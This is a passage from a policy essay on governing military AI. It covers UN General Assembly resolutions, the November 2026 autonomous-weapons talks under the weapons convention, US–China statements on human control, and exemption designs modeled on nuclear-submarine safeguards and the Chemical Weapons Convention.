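The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Resolution 80/58, from 2025, called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. Such resolutions are recommendations that can put a subject on the agenda and show how much support an idea has, but governments don't have to report whether they follow them.

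Support was weaker among the states that a nuclear limit would affect. Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, deals with the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

The Assembly also votes on a resolution on autonomous weapons each year. The United States voted for the first one in 2023. In November 2025 it voted against that year's resolution, as did Russia and three other states, while 156 voted in favour.

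### The weapons convention in November 2026

Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, and it last banned a whole type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Their draft would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting what they attack, where and for how long.

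The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to launch negotiations on a new protocol at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. In an earlier working paper for the group, it called the experts' draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for a binding instrument (ICRC). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations.

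The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. According to JURIST, a legal news service, governments will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished.

The main participants wanted different things:

| Participant | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
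| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year |
| Red Cross | Binding rules, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines, with five years to discuss them |
| Russia | No new law, because existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons |
| China | Support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one |

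The evidence on China is thin. It comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, which groups China with Iran and with European and NATO states. China's willingness would also require little sacrifice if the protocol banned only weapons that meet China's own definition of "unacceptable", since hardly any useful weapon does.

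American allies were divided over binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted them. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

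### Is the problem error or delegation?

Russia and some other military powers argued that the law of war is sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians, whether a soldier or a machine carries them out. On this view, a weapon that breaks the law is unlawful today, and a weapon would save lives if it followed the law better than a frightened soldier does.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, rejected this reasoning. She told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that an algorithm should not make life-and-death decisions and that better technology would not change that. She added that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot be held accountable for violating the law.

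The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operator cannot foresee the outcome of using force. The first ban would cover fewer weapons as engineers made them more reliable. The second would apply however accurate the weapons became, so it is a real limit on delegation and would be much harder for armed forces to accept.

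### How the consensus rule shaped the result

The parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia used this power from the first day, when it objected to the agenda. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates had to negotiate informally. Some diplomats accused Russia of deliberately using up the time available, but thought the American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept.

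Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. The word "instrument" allowed a compromise because supporters of a treaty can read it as a protocol and opponents can read it as a set of guidelines. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That is fair in one respect, because the experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But they must do it by consensus, so in 2028 any state will be able to block the text again or insist that it be voluntary.

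The rule also has the advantage of keeping the main military powers in the talks. A protocol they accepted would apply to the armies most likely to have autonomous weapons.

### Negotiating without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the weapons convention. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

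The treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows both the promise and the risk. Governments negotiated it in 1997 after failing to agree on a full ban within the weapons convention. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

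The departure of five states from the mine treaty is a real holdout effect, but it took more than 25 years and a major war in Europe to appear, and most members have stayed. A treaty on autonomous weapons might come under pressure sooner because an army can change a drone's software much faster than it can lay a minefield. Four of the five states are also missing from Spain's list of REAIM endorsers.

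### The United States and China on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment appears in one sentence of each government's account of the meeting and has no legal force.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. American diplomats put the same promise in the first version of the Political Declaration but removed it from the final text. The Lima statement would allow software alone to judge that missiles were on their way, as long as a president, with a few minutes to respond, gave the order to launch.

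Even so, the Lima statement reserves one military decision, the use of nuclear weapons, for people no matter how well software performs. The Seoul REAIM text had also called for human control over that decision, but China did not endorse that text, and the A Coruña text left the point out. Presidents have more reason to keep the Lima commitment than to protect the role of a junior analyst, because the commitment protects their own authority and reduces the danger of a war that neither side wants.

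Trump and Xi continued the talks in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These channels could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but they do not limit what either military delegates to AI.

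The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

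If the agreement between Trump and Xi covers any military decision, a person would have to help choose each of the 13,000 targets that American forces hit in Iran. If it covers only major actions, a president's approval of the war might be enough. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. In Geneva that same week, American delegates mentioned the presidents' discussion of human control but were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

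### What success would cover

The table compares the texts and talks by who takes part, what force they have and whether they reach beyond weapons.

| Text or talks | Members | Legal force | Who checks | Reach beyond weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | None | Each army's own staff | All military AI |
| REAIM text of 2026 | 45 states, without the United States or China | None | Nobody; governments may share information | All military AI |
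| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | All UN members can vote | Recommendations | Nobody | All military AI |
| Weapons convention | 128 parties | Undecided until 2028 | Undecided | None |
| US–China statements | Two states | None | Nobody | Unclear |

Suppose the experts finish a binding protocol in 2028 that requires a person to approve every attack. An army could still use software to select targets with 20 people instead of the more than 2,000 it once needed, because those 20 would approve the attacks. It could also let AI systems write intelligence assessments, plan supplies and choose which officers to promote, since none of these is an attack.

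The Political Declaration and the REAIM text cover such work, but like NATO's principles, they would let an army replace most of the people who do it, as long as the systems were reliable and someone was responsible for them. Even if all these talks succeeded on their present terms, armed forces could need far fewer people.

Diplomats have good reasons to start with weapons. An unlawful killing cannot be undone, unlike a ministry's payroll error, and governments that will not accept binding rules on killing are unlikely to accept them on office software. Human control over force also protects soldiers' ability to refuse an order, which is important to the gradual disempowerment argument.

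The weapons convention covers wars between states and, for parties that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It excludes riots and other internal disturbances, where citizens may most need its protection. Unless negotiators give the new protocol a wider scope, a government that keeps soldiers in control of its weapons abroad could still use autonomous ones against protesters at home.

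## Ways to write a narrower exemption

A legislator can accept that armed forces need some freedom from limits on AI delegation without exempting everything a government calls defence. Six designs would exempt less than most current clauses do. Two arms-control treaties include similar ideas for uranium and poison gas, with mixed results.

### Six designs

A law could exempt named functions instead of whole institutions. The list might include steering weapons in combat, jamming, and intercepting foreign communications. Everything else an army does would stay under the ordinary rules. The AI Act already exempts by purpose, but "defence" is broad enough that a ministry could claim the exemption for its recruitment software. With a list, that software would have to follow the same rules as a hospital's. Only parliament should be able to add to the list.

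A law could also put an exempt service under an equivalent-conduct clause like the one for warships. The clause would be stronger than the warship clause if it required the service to record which civilian rule it could not follow and why, and to show that record to an outside auditor.

Some limits could apply without any exemption, as the ban on torture does under the European human rights convention. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposed two such bans in 2025, one on AI making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and one on "AI generals" that issue battlefield orders to soldiers. A third limit, based on the gradual disempowerment argument, could allow only people to give or carry out an order to use force against a country's own population. The list has to be short, because each entry gives governments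 another reason to reject the whole text.

Under single waivers, a military service would apply for permission to use one system, for one task, until a fixed date. Section 1061 of the 2026 US defence act requires notice of the Pentagon's waivers but sets no time limit on them. A stricter version would let each waiver lapse unless someone other than the user renewed it.

Drafters could also put military uses in a separate annex that provides for security-cleared inspectors and secret records. The law would still cover these uses, but with different checks. Negotiators might agree on the main text and never finish the annex. To guard against this, the law could apply the civilian rules to armed forces until the annex took effect.

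A limit on large training runs would ignore purpose altogether. Training a model takes a measurable number of computing operations, and a law could cap that number or require a licence above it, whoever owns the computers. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as in the Sanders and Casar bill. A laboratory has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type from 2022, and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold in

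10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A cap like this restricts who can build the most capable models. It does not restrict how much work an army hands to the models it already has.

### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear law has had a narrow military exemption since the early 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called safeguards, to verify that they do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. The treaty allows nuclear-powered submarines, but inspectors cannot practically visit a submarine's reactor during a secret patrol.

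The solution is in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements, also known as INFCIRC/153. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material for a military use other than weapons, in four steps:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives and has not already promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.
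2. The state and the IAEA agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It neither approves the military activity nor gives the agency classified knowledge of it.

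Canada looked into using paragraph 14 in the late 1980s, according to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017). Canada planned to send uranium to a nuclear-armed state, which would enrich it and return it inside a reactor. One option was to end safeguards before the uranium left Canada, but IAEA officials wanted them to end as late as possible. Canada also considered a direct transfer between the two armed forces, which would have bypassed paragraph 14. It then dropped the plan, and no state had used paragraph 14 by 2017.

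Australia is now negotiating what would be the first arrangement under it. The country plans to operate eight nuclear-powered submarines with help from Britain and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS pact. The talks cover how to account for nuclear material at the new sites, and inspectors have visited relevant places and taken environmental samples, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. Australia and the IAEA had not reached agreement by 10 September, when Britain spoke for the three partners at the agency's Board of Governors. Once they agree, the arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", according to *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), from the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office.

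China has repeatedly put the project on the board's agenda. The partners call this political interference in talks that the IAEA is entitled to hold in confidence. According to an objection that the IAEA circulated in 2024, the fuel amounts to 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Australia replies that the fuel will arrive in welded power units, and that turning it into a weapon would take chemical plants that Australia does not have and will not seek. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna also points out that Australia's partners cannot send any fuel until the arrangement is in place. These are good safeguards against a quick diversion, but such reactors can run for about 30 years without refuelling, so this "temporary" exemption could last that long.

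Brazil is negotiating under a different clause, Article 13 of the joint agreement that it and Argentina have with the IAEA. The two countries regard propulsion as a peaceful use, so Article 13 provides for "special procedures", whereas paragraph 14 provides for no safeguards. Brazil (2026) told a treaty conference in May that it had been consulting the IAEA and the inspectorate it shares with Argentina on these procedures since 2022. The talks have not yet produced an agreed text. Brazil's submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. But a Brazilian paper published by the United Nations describes the fuel and reactor as made entirely in Brazil, so inspectors will have more stages of production to follow than in Australia.

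South Korea announced a similar programme in May 2026 and hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). Rauf argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026) that all three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. I agree that this is a risk, but the IAEA will at least know how much uranium is exempt, whereas the AI Act doesn't require anyone to report exempt systems.

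The Canadian question of when an exemption should start also arises for AI. A law could keep a model under the ordinary rules during training and testing, and exempt it only when a military unit starts using it for a listed function. The law would also have to cover imported models, or an army could avoid those rules by borrowing a finished model from an ally.

### A ban that binds armies

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no military exemption. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Many poisons also have ordinary uses, so the convention defines a weapon mainly by purpose. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention* text published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". Nitrogen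 mustard, for example, is both a chemical weapon and an old cancer drug. A hospital can justify holding a few grams of it, but no permitted purpose would justify a tonne in artillery shells.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for purposes that include medicine, industry, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel. An army may make small amounts of nerve agent to test its gas masks. A member may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection combined. In one respect the convention is stricter with soldiers than with police, because it bars soldiers from using tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters.

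A treaty on AI could borrow this test. It might ban drones that choose human targets by themselves, but let an army fly a few on a test range to learn how to shoot them down. Ten drones would be consistent with that purpose, but 10,000 would not. The test works less well for targeting software, because an army with one copy can make as many more as it needs in minutes.

### Managed access to secret sites

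According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or undeclared. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the procedure. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival. Until they get access, the inspectors can monitor the exits and check vehicles that leave.

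The host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see inside, an arrangement called managed access. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present
- have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a cover. The host may protect national security but may not use that right to conceal a violation.

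Random selection would suit AI records well. Suppose a law requires an officer to check the evidence for every target, and the records show no check in 5 per cent of cases. If inspectors draw 60 cases at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of finding at least one unchecked target, without needing to see the thousands of other files.

A serious weakness of challenge inspections is that governments do not request them. No member had done so by 2020, when Greengarden called the idea "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). A government may fear that a search will find nothing, or that the other side will demand one in return. Routine inspections avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation.

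### Three cases

Suppose a civilian law requires people to make important decisions and requires outside testing of the most capable models. A government wants to know what each design would do to three military systems:

- a targeting aid that ranks possible targets for officers, who approve each strike
- an AI agent that runs defence logistics, ordering spare parts, assigning lorries and paying suppliers without a clerk
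- a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, that a defence laboratory trains with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations

| Design | Targeting aid | Logistics agent | Laboratory's frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named functions | Exempt if target selection is on the list | Civilian rules apply, except to any listed combat supply | Civilian rules apply until a unit uses it for a listed function |
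| Equivalent conduct | Officers check targets properly unless the army can explain why they cannot | People make the important decisions, since the army would struggle to show that this is impracticable | The laboratory tests and secures it much as a company would |
| Fixed limits | No effect while people approve strikes | Little effect, unless it gives orders to soldiers in battle | It may not make nuclear launch decisions; training is unrestricted |
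| Single waivers | Permission for one campaign, then a new decision | Permission during an emergency, then people take over again | Permission for one training run |
| Military annex | Cleared inspectors sample the records | Cleared auditors check who makes decisions | Cleared testers examine it before use |
| Training limit | Usually none | None on the agent; may limit the model behind it | A cap forbids the run, or a licence sets conditions |

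Limiting the exemption to a list of named functions would make the most difference for the logistics agent. That matters for gradual disempowerment, because supply, pay and personnel offices employ far more people than targeting teams do. Secrecy is also a weaker reason to exempt these offices, although stocks of fuel and ammunition can reveal that an army is preparing to attack. A list would barely narrow the exemption for the targeting aid, because any army would insist on including target selection, so an annex is the better choice for that system.

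*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes using a system's function to decide whether it needs extra oversight. The oversight would apply to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if it only advises. An annex with this scope would cover the targeting aid but probably not the logistics agent. The proposed ban on "AI generals" would need careful wording, since software that sends a driver to the front with ammunition is arguably giving a soldier a battlefield order.

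### Keeping secrets during inspections

Governments will object that outside checks leak secrets. A domestic law can meet this objection fairly well by using inspectors who are citizens with security clearances and who read the records on the army's premises. The IAEA uses foreign inspectors, but if a state asks, the agency must be prepared to study especially sensitive designs on that state's premises, without taking them away.

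An army could also give inspectors a hash of each day's records, a short code computed from them. The hash does not reveal the contents, but if anyone later changed the records, the records would no longer match it. A matching hash would not prove that an officer who clicked "approve" had looked at the target. To test that, inspectors could insert false targets during exercises, much as airports show fake weapons on X-ray screens to keep their staff alert.

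The answer is much weaker between rival states. The host of a chemical inspection can log off its computers without hiding a tank of nerve agent, but in an AI inspection the computers hold the evidence. An enemy might learn from even 60 targeting files what the army looks for and how fast it works. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between transparency and security in arms control generally. There is also no test for delegation as simple as a test for a chemical.

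The 2025 proposal avoids the problem by having governments agree on common testing standards, such as how well a system must perform in unfamiliar terrain. Each government would then test its own systems with its own staff. This would protect secrets, but rivals would have to trust the results.

### Counting software

Inspectors cannot count AI models the way they count warheads, because a model can run in a thousand places at once and someone can copy it without leaving a trace that outsiders would see. The usual alternative is to count the things software needs. INFCIRC/153 directs the IAEA to concentrate on the stages that involve material from which a state could readily make a bomb. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a large training run, which needs chips and electricity.

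The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would use roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling, or about as much as 12,000 American homes. A run 100 times larger, completed in the same time on the same type of chip, would need about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid operators and analysts studying satellite images would notice a site of that size, but they could easily miss a 15-megawatt site on a military base. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, and engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap restrains less each year unless someone lowers it.

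It is even harder to tell when a finished model moves from military to civilian use, because models can be copied. A tax office can run a copy of a navy's model while the navy keeps using the original. Inspectors can tell when a submarine's uranium returns to civilian use because the same uranium cannot be in a submarine and a power station at once.

For limits on delegation, counting people may be more useful. A law could make a defence ministry report each year how many clerks, analysts and planners it employs, and how many decisions of each kind they make. If the number of analysts halved while intelligence reports doubled, that would not prove a breach, but inspectors would know where to investigate. The ministry could still employ people who approve whatever the software suggests.

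### Cheating by rivals

Some states will cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 inspectors were thought to have overseen the end of its declared programme, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Undeclared items at another location came to light only after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, when chemical weapons experts from the old regime revealed the site in August 2025. The inspectorate told the new authorities to secure the items because some might count as chemical weapons, and OPCW (2026) describes the visit that followed.

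The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members by December 2025. Despite some cheating, they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, and Syria alone gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A treaty can survive some cheating if cheaters gain little and the members that comply lose little by doing so.

An army can accept some limits on military AI and lose little, even if its rival doesn't accept them. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre argues that armed forces need rules because they want their weapons to work. After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively stopped using them for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, rather than ethics policies, for the slow adoption of AI. If he is right,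 requirements to test AI systems and keep people in charge of nuclear weapons are limits of this kind.

The reply fails where speed decides the battle. Scharre expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond with more autonomy until people can no longer supervise everything. A country that kept a person in each decision could then lose to one that did not. A single waiver might help by letting the country match its rival for as long as the rival's breach lasts. But the waiver would require early proof of the breach, and a government that already wanted to automate would be quick to suspect a breach.

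### Getting the great powers to sign

The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so great powers sometimes accept intrusive limits on their armed forces. But by the 1990s they had little use for poison gas, which is hard to control and adds little for a country that already has nuclear weapons. None of them sees so little use for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted the great powers by letting five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members agreed to go without. An AI treaty with a similar privilege might persuade the great powers to sign, but it would exempt the armies likely to delegate most.

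A country can adopt most of the six designs without other countries' agreement. Its parliament can list exempt functions, set expiry dates and appoint security-cleared inspectors for its own army. The Senate committee's text on autonomous weapons would do part of this in the United States by writing existing reviews into law. Like-minded states could also start without the others. The 2025 proposal recommends a voluntary group that would revise its standards as the technology changed and give each member a say in them.

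Rules adopted by one country or a small group of countries are weakest when a country fears invasion by a neighbour that has not adopted them, as the departures from the mine treaty show. They are also a poor way to limit training runs, because a limit adopted only by smaller countries would bind hardly anyone with enough chips to exceed it.
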